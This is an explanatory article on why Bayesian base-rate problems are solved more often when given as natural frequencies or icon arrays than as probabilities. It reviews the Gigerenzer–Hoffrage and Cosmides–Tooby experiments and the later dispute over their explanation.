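# Natural frequencies and icon arrays in Bayesian reasoning: why the same base-rate problem is solved more often in one format than in another

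## One base-rate problem written in three notations

A base-rate problem asks how likely a condition is in someone who shows a sign of it, such as how likely a disease is after a positive test. The answer depends on how well the sign tracks the condition and on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the condition. Bayes' rule combines the two.

Psychologists have tested people on base-rate problems since the 1960s. Most people fail when the facts come as probabilities or percentages. More succeed when the same facts come as counts of people, called natural frequencies. An icon array, a picture with one symbol per person, can raise the success rate further. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that the notation matters because it changes the computation.

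### The case in probabilities

Of 100 people, 10 are ill. A test comes back positive for 8 of these 10 and for 9 of the 90 who are healthy. How likely is it that someone who tests positive is ill? Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) used these numbers for an invented "Disease X" in an online experiment with adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*.

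In the probability format the solver reads that the probability of being ill is 10%, that an ill person tests positive with a probability of 80%, and that a healthy person does so with a probability of 10%. Write H for the hypothesis that the person is ill, –H for the alternative that the person is healthy, and D for the data, here the positive test. The upright bar means "given". Bayes' rule takes two products, one for the ill who test positive and one for the healthy who test positive, and divides the first by the sum of both:

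Ill and positive: p(H) × p(D|H) = .10 × .80 = .08

Healthy and positive: p(–H) × p(D|–H) = .90 × .10 = .09

Ill, given a positive test: p(H|D) = .08 / (.08 + .09) = .47

The base rate p(H) is the prior probability, the chance of illness before the test. The hit rate p(D|H) is what physicians call sensitivity, and p(D|–H) is the false-alarm rate. The problem does not state p(–H), so the solver has to subtract the 10% base rate from 100%. The numerator, .08, is the joint probability of being ill and testing positive. The denominator, .17, is the share of all people who test positive, ill or not. The result p(H|D) is the posterior probability, also called the positive predictive value when the data are a positive medical test. Here it is 47%, the share of people testing positive who are ill, while the hit rate of 80% is the share of ill people who test positive.

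Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, also express the rule as odds, where the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate. Here the prior odds are 10 to 90 and the ratio is 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9, which means that among the positives there are eight ill people for every nine healthy ones. When the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are equal, the ratio is 1 and the test result does not change the odds.

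### The case in counts

Written in natural frequencies, the problem is almost the same as the original description. Ten of every 100 people are ill. Eight of these 10 test positive, as do 9 of the 90 healthy people. How many of those who test positive are ill? The answer is 8 out of 17, again 47%. A table with four lettered cells shows where the 8 and the 17 come from.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
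|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | a = 8 | c = 9 | 17 |
| Test negative | b = 2 | d = 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, defines a natural frequency as a joint frequency, a count of cases in which two things hold at once, such as being ill and testing positive. Strictly, then, only the four cells a to d are natural frequencies. Because they add up to the whole sample, a solver can correctly add "8 of 10" and "9 of 90" to get "17 of 100", although adding numerators and denominators is a beginner's mistake with ordinary fractions.

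The letters also show what happens to the base rates. Let N be the whole sample, a + b + c + d. The base rate is (a + b)/N and the hit rate is a/(a + b). Bayes' rule has the solver multiply them, and the group size a + b cancels:

(a + b)/N × a/(a + b) = a/N

The same happens on the healthy side, where (c + d)/N × c/(c + d) = c/N. Put both results into the rule and N cancels as well:

p(H|D) = (a/N) / (a/N + c/N) = a/(a + c)

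In the numbers of the case, .10 × .80 is 10/100 × 8/10. The hit rate comes from dividing 8 by the 10 ill people, and the solver then multiplies by the same 10 to undo that division. Someone who starts from the counts can skip both steps. The base rate still matters, but the two counts already reflect it, since a larger share of ill people would have made the count a larger and the count c smaller. This is why Gigerenzer and Hoffrage write that "Neglect of base rates is perfectly rational in natural sampling". They add that the short formula corresponds to a proposition in Bayes' 1763 essay, while the long one appears in today's social-science textbooks.

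### The case as a picture, and what a solver must be able to do

An icon array for this problem has 100 small figures of four types, one for each combination of health and test result. Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?*, placed figures of the same type next to each other to make counting easier. Pighin and colleagues, in an animated version, used shape to show health and colour to show the test result. The solver counts the 17 figures with a positive test, then the 8 ill ones among them, and can ignore the other 83. There is no need to add the 8 ill and 9 healthy figures, since the solver can count straight through both groups.

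The problem Gigerenzer and colleagues drew in this way is about a school of magic with 20 students. Five have a wand, and 4 of these also have a magic hat. Of the 15 without a wand, 12 have a hat. A child who counts the students with hats gets 16, sees that 4 of them have a wand, and reports "4 out of 16".

The same researchers listed the skills that each notation requires.

| Notation | What the solver must understand | What the solver must pick out | What the solver must do |
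|---|---|---|---|
| Probability format | Fractions, decimals or percentages, including conditional ones | Base rate, its complement, hit rate and false-alarm rate | Multiply, add and divide fractions |
| Natural frequencies | Written whole numbers | The counts a and c | Add two whole numbers |
| Icon array | That the last number counted is the size of the group | The figures of types a and c | Count |

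With natural frequencies, the solver can skip the division and leave the answer as a pair of whole numbers. An answer of ".08 out of .17" would be just as correct, but people rarely phrase answers that way. The top row is also harder than it may look to a reader at ease with percentages. In a representative sample of United States citizens that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, 30% could not turn 1% into 10 out of 1,000, and 75% could not turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage.

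These skills are necessary but not sufficient, because the solver must also choose the right numbers and combine them correctly. Most of the remaining difficulty is probably in the middle column of the table. The text with natural frequencies contains the numbers 100, 10, 8, 90 and 9, and a solver must ignore 100, 10 and 90. Pighin and colleagues list typical wrong answers to this problem: 10 out of 100, 8 out of 10, 8 out of 100 and 17 out of 100. Each is a true statement about the sample. Someone who answers "17 out of 100" has correctly added a and c, but has given the share of the whole sample that tests positive, when the question asks what share of the positives are ill. The arithmetic is simple, yet the pooled success rate with natural frequencies is only 24%, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss's (2018) *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

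### Counts that have lost the base rate

Whole numbers alone do not give natural frequencies their advantage. Suppose the solver reads that 80 of every 100 ill people test positive, and so do 10 of every 100 healthy people. These are normalised frequencies, meaning that both groups have been rescaled to the same size. Because only a tenth of the population is ill, the solver has to scale each number back to its group's true size, 80 × .10 = 8 and 10 × .90 = 9, before adding. The probability format requires the same multiplications. Since 80 and 10 look like a and c, the solver may skip this step and answer 80 out of 90, or 89%, which would be right if half the population were ill.

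The same sentence can express a natural frequency or a normalised one, depending on the count it is paired with. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 are ill. "80 of the 100 ill people test positive" is a natural frequency when paired with "90 of the 900 healthy people test positive". It is a normalised frequency when paired with "10 of 100 healthy people test positive", because both groups are then given as 100 even though the sample has nine times as many healthy people as ill people.

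In *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) complained that readers of their earlier work had taken "frequency format" to mean frequencies of any kind, so they adopted the term "natural frequencies". Their 1995 experiments had already found that relative frequencies, such as "80% of women with breast cancer", were no more helpful than probabilities. The confusion continued despite the new term. In 2011 an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for communicating the benefits and harms of a treatment. Gigerenzer replied that it had compared simple percentages with simple counts, such as 20 in every 1,000 people getting diarrhoea from a drug. A simple count involves one event and no base rate, so the format has no computation to shorten. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because the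 case for natural frequencies depends on the cancellation described above and gives no reason to expect a benefit where nothing cancels.

### Where natural frequencies come from

The word "natural" refers to how the counts are collected. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing. Over her life she has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to work out that the probability of disease is 8/(8 + 95), or about 8%. She took people as they came, without deciding in advance how many sick ones to see. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call this natural sampling, a term they took from Gernot Kleiter. Her tallies also show how many cases the estimate is based on, which a probability alone does not. A count of 800 out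 of 10,300 gives the same proportion as 8 out of 103 but is a far safer basis for a judgement.

To measure how good a test is, a researcher usually recruits ill and healthy people separately, perhaps 100 of each. The study gives the test's hit rate and false-alarm rate, but it cannot give the base rate, because the researcher fixed the share of ill people at one half before testing anyone.

Counts that include the base rate must be reworked when the base rate changes. If the test is given to a population in which only 1% are ill, "8 out of 17" no longer applies, and the solver must build a new sample. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive, so the answer is 8 out of 107, or about 7%. In the probability format, only the base rate changes, from 10% to 1%, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. C. Lewis and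 G. Keren cited this as an advantage of probabilities in a 1999 comment on the frequency experiments.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answered that hit rates and false-alarm rates often change between populations. Mammography detects a smaller share of cancers in younger women, who also have cancer less often. When a test measures something continuous, people choose the cut-off for a "positive" result partly based on the base rate, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate shift with it. This is a good reason to look up the rates for each population, but little reason to prefer counts, since a sample built with an outdated hit rate is as wrong as a formula that contains one. When the rates do hold steady, probabilities are easier to reuse with a new base rate, and a person who prefers counts has to know how to recalculate them.

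### What counts as a correct answer

Whether a person has "solved" the problem depends partly on the researcher's scoring rule. The exact answer to the worked case is 47.06%. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage required the number to equal the Bayesian value, allowing for rounding up or down to a full percentage point, and the written working to show a Bayesian calculation, an equivalent drawing, or a recognised shortcut. Both 47% and 48% would meet the first requirement. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage later accepted any number within one percentage point of the Bayesian value and did not require working. Pighin and colleagues, whose participants typed two numbers into "__ out of __", accepted any pair with the right ratio, such as 8 out of 17 or 16 out of 34.

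Scoring only the final number can give people credit for wrong reasoning. In the wand problem the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 80%, so the posterior probability equals the base rate, and a child who repeats "5 out of 20" has given the same ratio as the correct "4 out of 16". One of the 19 problems that Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage analysed has a Bayesian answer of 0.03% and a base rate of 0.024%, so both fall within a margin of one percentage point. Wrong answers can also be ambiguous, since somebody who answers "10%" to the worked case may have copied the base rate or the false-alarm rate, and only the working would show which.

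Strict scoring rules err in the other direction, by failing solvers for reasoning that would pass on another problem. When a condition is rare, a solver can save a step by applying the false-positive rate to everyone instead of only to the healthy, and the answer barely changes. In the 1995 mammography problem, where the base rate is 1%, this shortcut gives 7.7% instead of the exact 7.8%, and the solver is marked correct. The same shortcut in the worked case gives .08/(.08 + .10), or 44%, which is marked wrong under all three rules.

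The effect of all this on the published figures varies. For one problem, about a taxi in an accident, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage report that scoring the numbers alone gave slightly different percentages from scoring them together with the working and a later interview. Their decision in 1995 to accept undivided fractions and forgive division errors may have mattered more. Under that rule, they found 46% correct with natural frequencies and 16% with probabilities. An answer such as "8 out of 17" needs no division but a percentage does, so penalising division errors would have widened the gap between the formats for a reason unrelated to Bayes' rule.

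## 1960s to 1996: from base-rate neglect to the frequency-format experiments

All these scoring rules judge people's answers against Bayes' rule. Early probability theorists instead judged the theory against the intuitions of reasonable people, and changed the theory when the two clashed. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, recall that Pierre Laplace called probability theory "only good sense reduced to calculus". By the 1970s, psychologists treated such clashes as proof that the intuition was wrong.

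### From urns to written problems

According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the first psychologists to test whether adults reason in line with Bayes' rule were Rouanet in France in 1961 and Ward Edwards in the United States later in the decade. A typical task of that period used two urns, one with 70 red and 30 black balls and the other with 30 red and 70 black. The experimenter picked an urn at random, drew some balls from it, and asked how likely it was that they came from the mostly red urn.

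Suppose the experimenter draws 12 balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 black. Each red ball multiplies the odds on the mostly red urn by 7/3, and each black ball divides them by 7/3. Four of the reds cancel the four blacks, which leaves (7/3)⁴, or odds of about 30 to 1 and a probability of .97. Most people answered about .7 to a problem with this solution, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Their answer is in the right direction but much too low, since Bayes' rule gives .7 after a single red ball.

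Psychologists called this caution conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments to find what affects it. It stayed the same when they changed the prior probabilities or gave people more data, but it shrank when each draw carried less information. Participants learned more when their answers affected a payoff. In the 1968 paper *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards (2013) described how people change their opinions as "very orderly" and usually proportional to the numbers that Bayes' theorem gives.

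In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that man "is not a Bayesian at all". In one of their problems, people read a personality sketch of a graduate student called Tom W. and judged which field he was likely to be studying. They went by how well Tom matched their stereotype of each field and ignored the base rates, which were the shares of students in each field. Kahneman and Tversky called this judging by similarity the representativeness heuristic. In 1980 Maya Bar-Hillel described the habit of ignoring base rates, the "base-rate fallacy", as among the "matters of established fact".

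Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, point out that the supposed error had changed direction. People in the urn studies gave new evidence too little weight, while people with written problems gave it too much. Because the tasks differed, the two findings are easier to reconcile than the two verdicts. When two urns are equally likely at the start, ignoring the base rate does not change the answer (though Phillips and Edwards did vary the starting probabilities). Urn participants also watched evidence arrive, whereas the later participants read a summary of it, and Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed in 2021 that learning from experience explains the reversal.

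### The cab, the Harvard test and the mammogram

Much of the argument that people reason poorly came to rest on a few short word problems. In the cab problem, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness, who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, says the cab was Blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was Blue is (.15 × .80) / (.15 × .80 + .85 × .20), or 41%, so the cab was more likely Green. Someone who relies on the witness alone answers 80%.

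Cosmides and Tooby object that a solver need not take the share of Blue cabs in the city as the prior. Drivers at a small company might have less training and so more accidents, or might flee more often because they can't afford higher insurance premiums. They are right that 41% is not the only defensible answer, but their objection gives less support to 80%. With this witness, 80% follows only if the cab was equally likely to be Blue or Green before the witness spoke. Since there are 85 Green cabs for every 15 Blue ones, each Blue cab would have to be nearly six times as likely as a Green one to hit someone and drive off.

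In 1978 W. Casscells and two colleagues gave a shorter problem to faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. A disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease? The intended answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the one who is ill tests positive and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy, so about 1 in 51 people with a positive result has the disease. Only 18% gave that answer, and 45% said 95%. Tversky and Kahneman cited the result as a sign that even highly educated people often fail to appreciate base rates. But the problem leaves out the hit rate, which the solver has to assume is 100%, and doesn't explain what a "false positive rate" is.

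The mammography problem comes from David Eddy's 1982 work on physicians. In the version Gigerenzer and Hoffrage use, 1% of women at routine screening have breast cancer, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 9.6%, so a woman with a positive mammogram has a 7.8% probability of cancer. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated this probability at between 70% and 80%, which is about ten times too high. Cosmides and Tooby describe Eddy's survey as informal, so the figure of 95 is probably rough.

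### What a calculator does with binary numbers

From results like these, many psychologists concluded that the mind has no procedure for Bayesian inference. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied in 1995 that the experiments could not show this. A pocket calculator designed for Arabic numerals produces garbage if someone enters binary numbers, even though it can multiply. Similarly, a person might have a Bayesian algorithm that works on one notation and fails on another, and an experimenter who uses only the second notation would never detect it. Cosmides and Tooby use the same comparison, pointing out that a calculator built for base 10 reads a binary "10" as ten instead of two.

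Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that such an algorithm would need counts rather than percentages. Percentages became common only in the 19th century, mainly for interest and taxes, whereas animals have always met events one after another. Foraging studies have found that bumblebees, ducks, rats and ants respond closely to changes in how often things happen. If human reasoning about chance evolved under similar conditions, it would work on counts of cases people had experienced.

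The calculator argument shows that wrong answers to probability questions do not prove that an ability is missing, but it gives no reason to believe that the ability exists. Better answers with counts would not show that it exists either, because counts also shorten the arithmetic. All four predictions that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested follow from the arithmetic alone, so they would hold for a solver who has no evolved algorithm and simply finds short calculations easier than long ones.

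The predictions use a distinction between format, which is the notation (probabilities or counts), and menu, which is the choice of facts to give. The standard menu gives the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while the short menu gives only the joint figure and the total needed for the answer. Combining each format with each menu produces four versions of the mammography problem.

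| | Standard menu | Short menu |
|---|---|---|
| Probability format | 1% have cancer; 80% chance of a positive test with cancer; 9.6% without | 10.3% chance of a positive test; 0.8% chance of cancer and a positive test |
| Frequency format | 10 of 1,000 have cancer; 8 of these 10 test positive; so do 95 of the other 990 | 103 of 1,000 test positive; 8 of 1,000 have cancer and test positive |

With probabilities, the short menu requires only dividing 0.8 by 10.3, while the standard menu requires the full formula. With counts, the solver divides 8 by 103 under either menu. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore predicted that people would do better with counts than with probabilities, and that a short menu would help with probabilities but make no difference with counts. They also predicted that people would do no better with relative frequencies than with probabilities, because the calculation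 is the same.

### Study 1: four versions of fifteen problems

The participants were 60 students at the University of Salzburg, most of them in psychology, with a median age of 21. None knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked on two versions of 15 problems, including the mammography and cab problems. Half the students received standard-menu probabilities and short-menu counts, and the other half received short-menu probabilities and standard-menu counts. Each student's 30 tasks were split between two sessions a week apart, and the two versions of a problem never appeared in the same session.

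Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked the students to write down their working, including any drawings, and to mark whether each answer was a calculation or a guess. When the notes were unclear, they interviewed the student afterwards. This let them see how students reached their answers. One student, for example, worked out Bayes' rule for himself from a problem stated in probabilities. The problem was about German measles in pregnancy, and he drew a beam that stood for all children. The base rate of severe prenatal damage was 0.5%, so he cut that much off the right-hand end. The mother had had measles in 40% of the cases with damage, so he kept 40% of that piece. She had had it in 0.01% of the cases without damage, so he kept 0.01% of the rest of the beam. He then compared the right-hand piece with the two pieces together and got the correct answer, 95%.

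In the probability format, 16% of answers were Bayesian with the standard menu and 28% with the short menu. In the frequency format, 46% were Bayesian with the standard menu and 50% with the short menu. The probability format with the standard menu had the lowest share of Bayesian answers in all 15 problems.

The first two predictions held, and the third nearly did. The short menu added 12 percentage points with probabilities and about 4 with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attributed the 4 points to one saved addition, since the short menu gives the 103 directly and the standard menu requires adding 8 and 95. The design also rules out the simpler explanation that people did better with counts because they had fewer numbers to handle, since they solved more problems with three counts (46%) than with two probabilities (28%).

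These are percentages of answers. The 60 students gave 1,774 answers, and a student who had found a good method could use it many times, so the result generalises less safely to new people than the number of answers might suggest. But the difference was consistent across 15 problems, so it is unlikely that one oddly worded text produced it.

### Study 2: percentages of people

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the fourth prediction in a separate study, which they had run first. Fifteen students at the University of Konstanz each worked on 72 tasks in six one-hour sessions over three weeks. The tasks came from 24 problems, half written as single-event probabilities ("the probability is 80% that she will get a positive mammography") and half as relative frequencies ("80% of women"). Each problem appeared in three menus: the standard one, the short one, and a hybrid with the base rate, the hit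 rate and the total share of positives.

Of the 540 answers to each notation, 66 (12%) were Bayesian with probabilities and 60 (11%) with relative frequencies. Describing groups of women made no difference as long as the numbers were still percentages. The share of Bayesian answers did vary by menu, from 6% for the standard menu to 11% for the hybrid and 17.5% for the short one.

The students were also inconsistent. Each student answered each problem in all three menus, which gave 360 sets of three answers, and only 16 of these sets showed the same method throughout. The three questions in a set were mathematically the same, but the highest and lowest answers differed by 40.5 percentage points on average. Marc, a 22-year-old biology student, put the risk in the German measles problem at 40% with the standard menu, 0.1% with the hybrid and 95.7% with the short one. The last answer is correct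 apart from a small slip, and he reached it by converting the percentages into numbers of children, 10 out of 210 of whom would be unharmed.

The students got no feedback on their answers, and practice barely increased the share of Bayesian answers over the first 36 tasks. With the standard menu, that share rose from 4% in the first three sessions to 8% in the last three.

Study 2 had no condition with counts, so comparing relative frequencies with natural frequencies means comparing two different groups of students. Students in Study 2 also always had to give the probability of a single event, even when the facts concerned groups. Those who had read a statement about 80% of women might have done better if asked for a number of women.

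### How people went wrong

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had the participants' written working, so they could sort the wrong answers by method. The table shows the answer each method gives to the mammography problem, where the right answer is 7.8%. The last two columns give each method's share of all answers in each study.

| Method | What the solver does | Answer | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
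| Joint occurrence | Multiplies base rate by hit rate, or picks the joint figure | 0.8% | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| Fisherian | Takes the hit rate as the answer | 80% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| Multiply all | Multiplies every figure given in a short or hybrid menu | 0.08% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Likelihood subtraction | Subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate | 70.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| False-alarm complement | Subtracts the false-alarm rate from 100% | 90.4% | – | 3.4% |
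| Base rate only | Repeats the base rate | 1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Some students adjusted the joint figure or the hit rate by up to five percentage points, so a Fisherian might answer 75%. In Study 1, these adjusted forms made up another 6.7% and 2.9% of answers, respectively. The name "Fisherian" is a joke about researchers who use R. A. Fisher's significance tests. A significance level is the probability of the data if a hypothesis is true, but many people misread it as the probability that the hypothesis is true. Fisherians make the same mistake when they base their answer on the hit rate.

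The hybrid menu in Study 2 led participants to use additional methods, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage interpreted as trial and error. One was to multiply the proportion of positive tests by the hit rate. For the mammography problem this gives .103 × .80, or 8.2%, which is close to the correct answer only by coincidence.

People who made the most common mistake, joint occurrence, took the base rate fully into account but left out the false alarms, or in the short menu the total number of positives. Across all methods, people neglected the false-alarm rate about as often as the base rate (31% and 32% of the time in Study 1). "Base-rate neglect" therefore describes only about half of what went wrong. The term fits Eddy's physicians better. Their answers of 70% to 80% are what a solver gets from the hit rate alone (80%) or from likelihood subtraction (70.4%), both of which ignore the base rate.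 The answers do not show which method the physicians used, if either.

Counts reduced some mistakes more than others. Answers using the Fisherian method or its adjusted form fell from 99 with probabilities to 55 with counts, while joint occurrence in the short menu accounted for 97 answers in each format. In that menu, the solver reads that 8 in 1,000 women have cancer and a positive test, and can copy the figure. Counts make the calculation easier, but the solver still has to recognize that the question is about the 103 women who test positive, not all 1,000.

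Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also concluded that a rough Bayesian intuition guides even the wrong methods. Joint occurrence comes closer to the right answer the more people test positive, and students used it more often in such problems (correlations of .36 in Study 1 and .47 in Study 2). The Fisherian method is exact when the condition and the clue are equally common, and students used it more often when the two were close (correlations of –.49 and –.59 with the size of the mismatch). This evidence is thin, because the correlations in Study 1 cover only 15 problems, and with so few, chance alone often produces a correlation of .36.

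### What the Salzburg design left open

The students had plenty of time and practice, unlike a patient who reads a leaflet once. They spent an average of 73 minutes on the first session of Study 1 and 53 on the second, or about four minutes per problem, and the share of Bayesian answers rose from 30% to 38% between sessions. The request to write down their working may also have led some students to calculate where they would otherwise have guessed. These conditions do not obviously favour counts over probabilities, but they suggest that the 46% is higher than a single, hurried attempt would produce. The leniency towards division errors, if anything, narrowed the gap between the formats.

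A more serious problem is that the question changed along with the data. Students given probabilities were asked, "What is the probability that she actually has breast cancer? ___%". Students given counts were asked how many of a new sample of women with positive mammograms had cancer, and they answered in the form "___ out of ___". The second question specifies the group that belongs in the denominator, and its two blanks show that the answer needs two numbers. Some of the 30-point gap might therefore come from the question rather than the format of the data, and Study 1 cannot separate the two effects.

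### The Casscells problem, changed piece by piece

Cosmides and Tooby could separate them because they changed one thing at a time. They started from a stronger version of the evolutionary argument. They wrote that no sense organ can perceive that today's hunt in the north canyon has a .25 probability of success. A hunter can only observe that 5 of the last 20 hunts there succeeded. A count also shows how many cases the estimate is based on, is easy to update (to 5 out of 21 after another failure), and lets the hunter re-sort the same memories later, for instance by season. Cosmides and Tooby therefore expected people to reason best when both the facts and the answer were frequencies.

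Cosmides and Tooby chose the Casscells problem because most people tested on it at Harvard Medical School had got it wrong. They assigned 25 Stanford students to each condition and gave each student only one problem, so practice does not complicate the results as it does in the Salzburg study. They scored only the final answer.

In the original wording, 12% of the students gave the correct answer, 2%, and 56% answered 95%, much as at Harvard. The first rewritten version changed several things at once. It stated that the test always detects the disease, explained what a false positive is, and gave the false positive rate as 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people, with "5%" in brackets. It also described a random sample of 1,000 Americans picked by lottery, and asked how many of the people who test positive will have the disease, "___ out of ___". With this version, 56% of students answered correctly.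 When four extra questions first led students through the intermediate numbers, 76% answered correctly.

Next they deleted the percentages in brackets. Without the extra questions, 72% of students answered correctly, and 80% did in a repeat. Over both rounds, 76% answered correctly when given counts alone, compared with 60% when given counts and percentages. The percentages added no information, but some students probably tried to calculate with them.

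For the fourth experiment they added a picture of 100 squares, one for each person, and raised the base rate to 1 in 100 because 1,000 squares would not fit on the page. One group received a completed picture, with the ill person circled and all the positives filled in. The other group had to circle and fill in the squares themselves before answering. The correct answer was 1 out of 6, or 1 out of 5 for those who rounded down.

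| Version of the problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 12% |
| Clearer wording, still with a percentage and a question about one person's chance | 36% |
| Counts with percentages in brackets | 60% |
| Counts only | 76% |
| Counts with a finished picture | 76% |
| Counts with a picture that the student fills in | 92% |

Adding a finished picture to the counts did not improve performance. Its squares were scattered, so students had to search for the filled ones, and nothing required them to use it. The 92% for the active picture is the paper's most striking figure, but it represents only 23 of 25 students, and Cosmides and Tooby note that two of the 23 seem to have written "1 out of 5" for the wrong reason, forgetting that the ill person also tests positive. Without those two, the figure is 84%, and the advantage over the other count versions shrinks from 16 points to 8,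 which could easily be chance with groups of this size. Students in this condition also had to work out who was ill and who tested positive before they answered, so the drawing served partly the same purpose as the extra questions in the first experiment.

The second row of the table shows the effect of clearer wording alone. Cosmides and Tooby supplied the hit rate and explained false positives, but they still gave the false-positive rate as 5% and asked for the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease. The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 36%. Seven of the nine students who answered correctly left calculations on the page, and all seven had imagined a population and counted people in it. One wrote "51 positive/1000 total". The only student whose notes showed an attempt at Bayes' formula got the wrong answer, 99.905%.

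They also asked why so many people answer 95%. One defence of the Harvard doctors is that they were good Bayesians. Physicians usually test people who already have symptoms, so a doctor who knows nothing about the disease might start from even odds, and with a prior of 50% the correct answer is 95.2%. Another possibility is that people misread the 5% "false positive rate" as the share of positive results that are false, and conclude that the other 95% are true.

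Both explanations predict an answer of 95% when the false-positive rate is 5%, so Cosmides and Tooby raised the rate to 40%. A Bayesian who assumed even odds would then answer 100/140, or 71%, and someone who misread the term would answer 60%. One of the 25 students answered 71%, and 15 answered 60%. If Stanford students can stand in for doctors, this rules out the idea that the doctors had assumed even odds. It is weaker evidence for the misreading, because the false-alarm complement from Study 2 also produces 95% and 60%, and a student can subtract the rate from 100% without clearly understanding it. When the text explained false positives properly, the share answering 95% fell from 56% to 32%. Misunderstanding the term thus accounts for some of these answers, but providing the definition did not eliminate them.

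The experiments that bear most directly on the Salzburg results changed only the question. When the text gave a percentage, 36% of participants were right when asked for one person's chance and 64% when asked how many people. When the text gave counts, 76% were right when asked how many people and 56% when asked for one person's chance. Across the comparable conditions, 73% were right when both text and question used counts, 59% when only the question did, 56% when only the text did, and 38% when neither did. The form of the question mattered at least as much as the form of the text, and the two effects were additive. It made no difference whether the text specified a sample of 1,000 people or left the size open.

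If the same holds for the Salzburg problems, perhaps half the gap between the formats came from how the question was asked. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who had seen the results before publication, noted that mixing the formats cut the effect roughly in half. The 59% also casts doubt on the lesson of Study 2, because people can do quite well with a percentage when the question asks for a number of people, and no question in Study 2 did.

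The Casscells problem is unusually easy, though. The test detects every case, so the solver has no hit rate to apply, and the disease is so rare that several shortcuts give nearly the right answer. The text says that 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, which is strictly a normalised frequency, because a sample of 1,000 people contains only 999 healthy ones. Using 50 instead of 49.95 makes little difference here, but if 10% of people were ill, the solver would have to scale the 50 down to 45. The "percentage" versions were also easier than they could have been, since they always gave the base rate as 1/1000 and never as 0.1%. The 76% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how people would do on the mammography problem, even with counts.

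Cosmides and Tooby concluded that the mind contains mechanisms that carry out at least part of the calculus of probability, and that these take frequencies as input. *Ending the Rationality Wars*, a later paper on their dispute with Kahneman and Tversky, argues that the conflict "has been greatly exaggerated" and that most of it disappears without the rhetoric. The data seem to support this. Only 12% of the Stanford students solved the original problem, as Kahneman and Tversky's view would predict. Tversky and Kahneman had also found in 1983 that a different error, judging two things together more likely than one of them alone, becomes rarer when people think in frequencies.

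The evolutionary claim goes beyond what the experiments tested. The students read sentences containing numerals rather than watching patients arrive one by one, and Cosmides and Tooby accept that human ancestors had no such sentences and that many languages have few number words. In their view, schooling supplies the numerals and the arithmetic, which then activate an older system for reasoning about events. But a student could learn at school to sort people into groups and count them, and Cosmides and Tooby also suggest that the successful students may have done nothing more than this.

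## 1999 onward: the dispute over why natural frequencies help

In 1999, several psychologists began to dispute Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation of why natural frequencies help. They accepted that people solve more problems with natural frequencies than with probabilities. But they argued that if the successful students only sorted people into groups and counted them, any format that shows the groups clearly might have helped them as much.

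### Two accounts and what each predicts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation, the ecological rationality account, combines a computational claim with an evolutionary one. They argue that natural frequencies leave less to calculate because the counts already contain the base rate. They also argue that "the mind is tuned to frequency formats" (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) because people met events one by one long before anyone wrote percentages.

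Barbey and Sloman (2007) pointed out in *Base-rate respect* that these claims are independent. A person can accept that counts shorten the calculation and still reject the evolutionary explanation. The strongest version of that explanation, which they trace to Cosmides and Tooby among others, also proposes a mental module that accepts only natural frequencies and works outside conscious control.

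On the nested sets account, natural frequencies help because they make it easy to see which group lies inside which. In the Disease X problem, the 8 ill people who test positive are part of the 17 who test positive, and those 17 are part of the 100 people tested. A solver who sees this knows that the 17 belongs in the denominator. On this account, a diagram or well-written percentages could also show the nesting. Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues proposed in 1999 that people solve such problems by building mental models of the possible cases, which a clear description makes easier. Barbey and Sloman tie nested sets to a theory of two reasoning systems. In this theory, an associative system answers quickly from similarity or memory, while a slower, rule-based system can work with sets if the problem displays them.

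Both camps use numerals as an analogy. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare the mind to a calculator that needs the right numerals, and Barbey and Sloman note that the usual method of long division works on Arabic numerals but not on Roman ones. The analogy fits any theory in which format matters, so it favours neither account.

All these views predict that natural frequencies will beat probabilities. They part ways over less usual versions of a problem.

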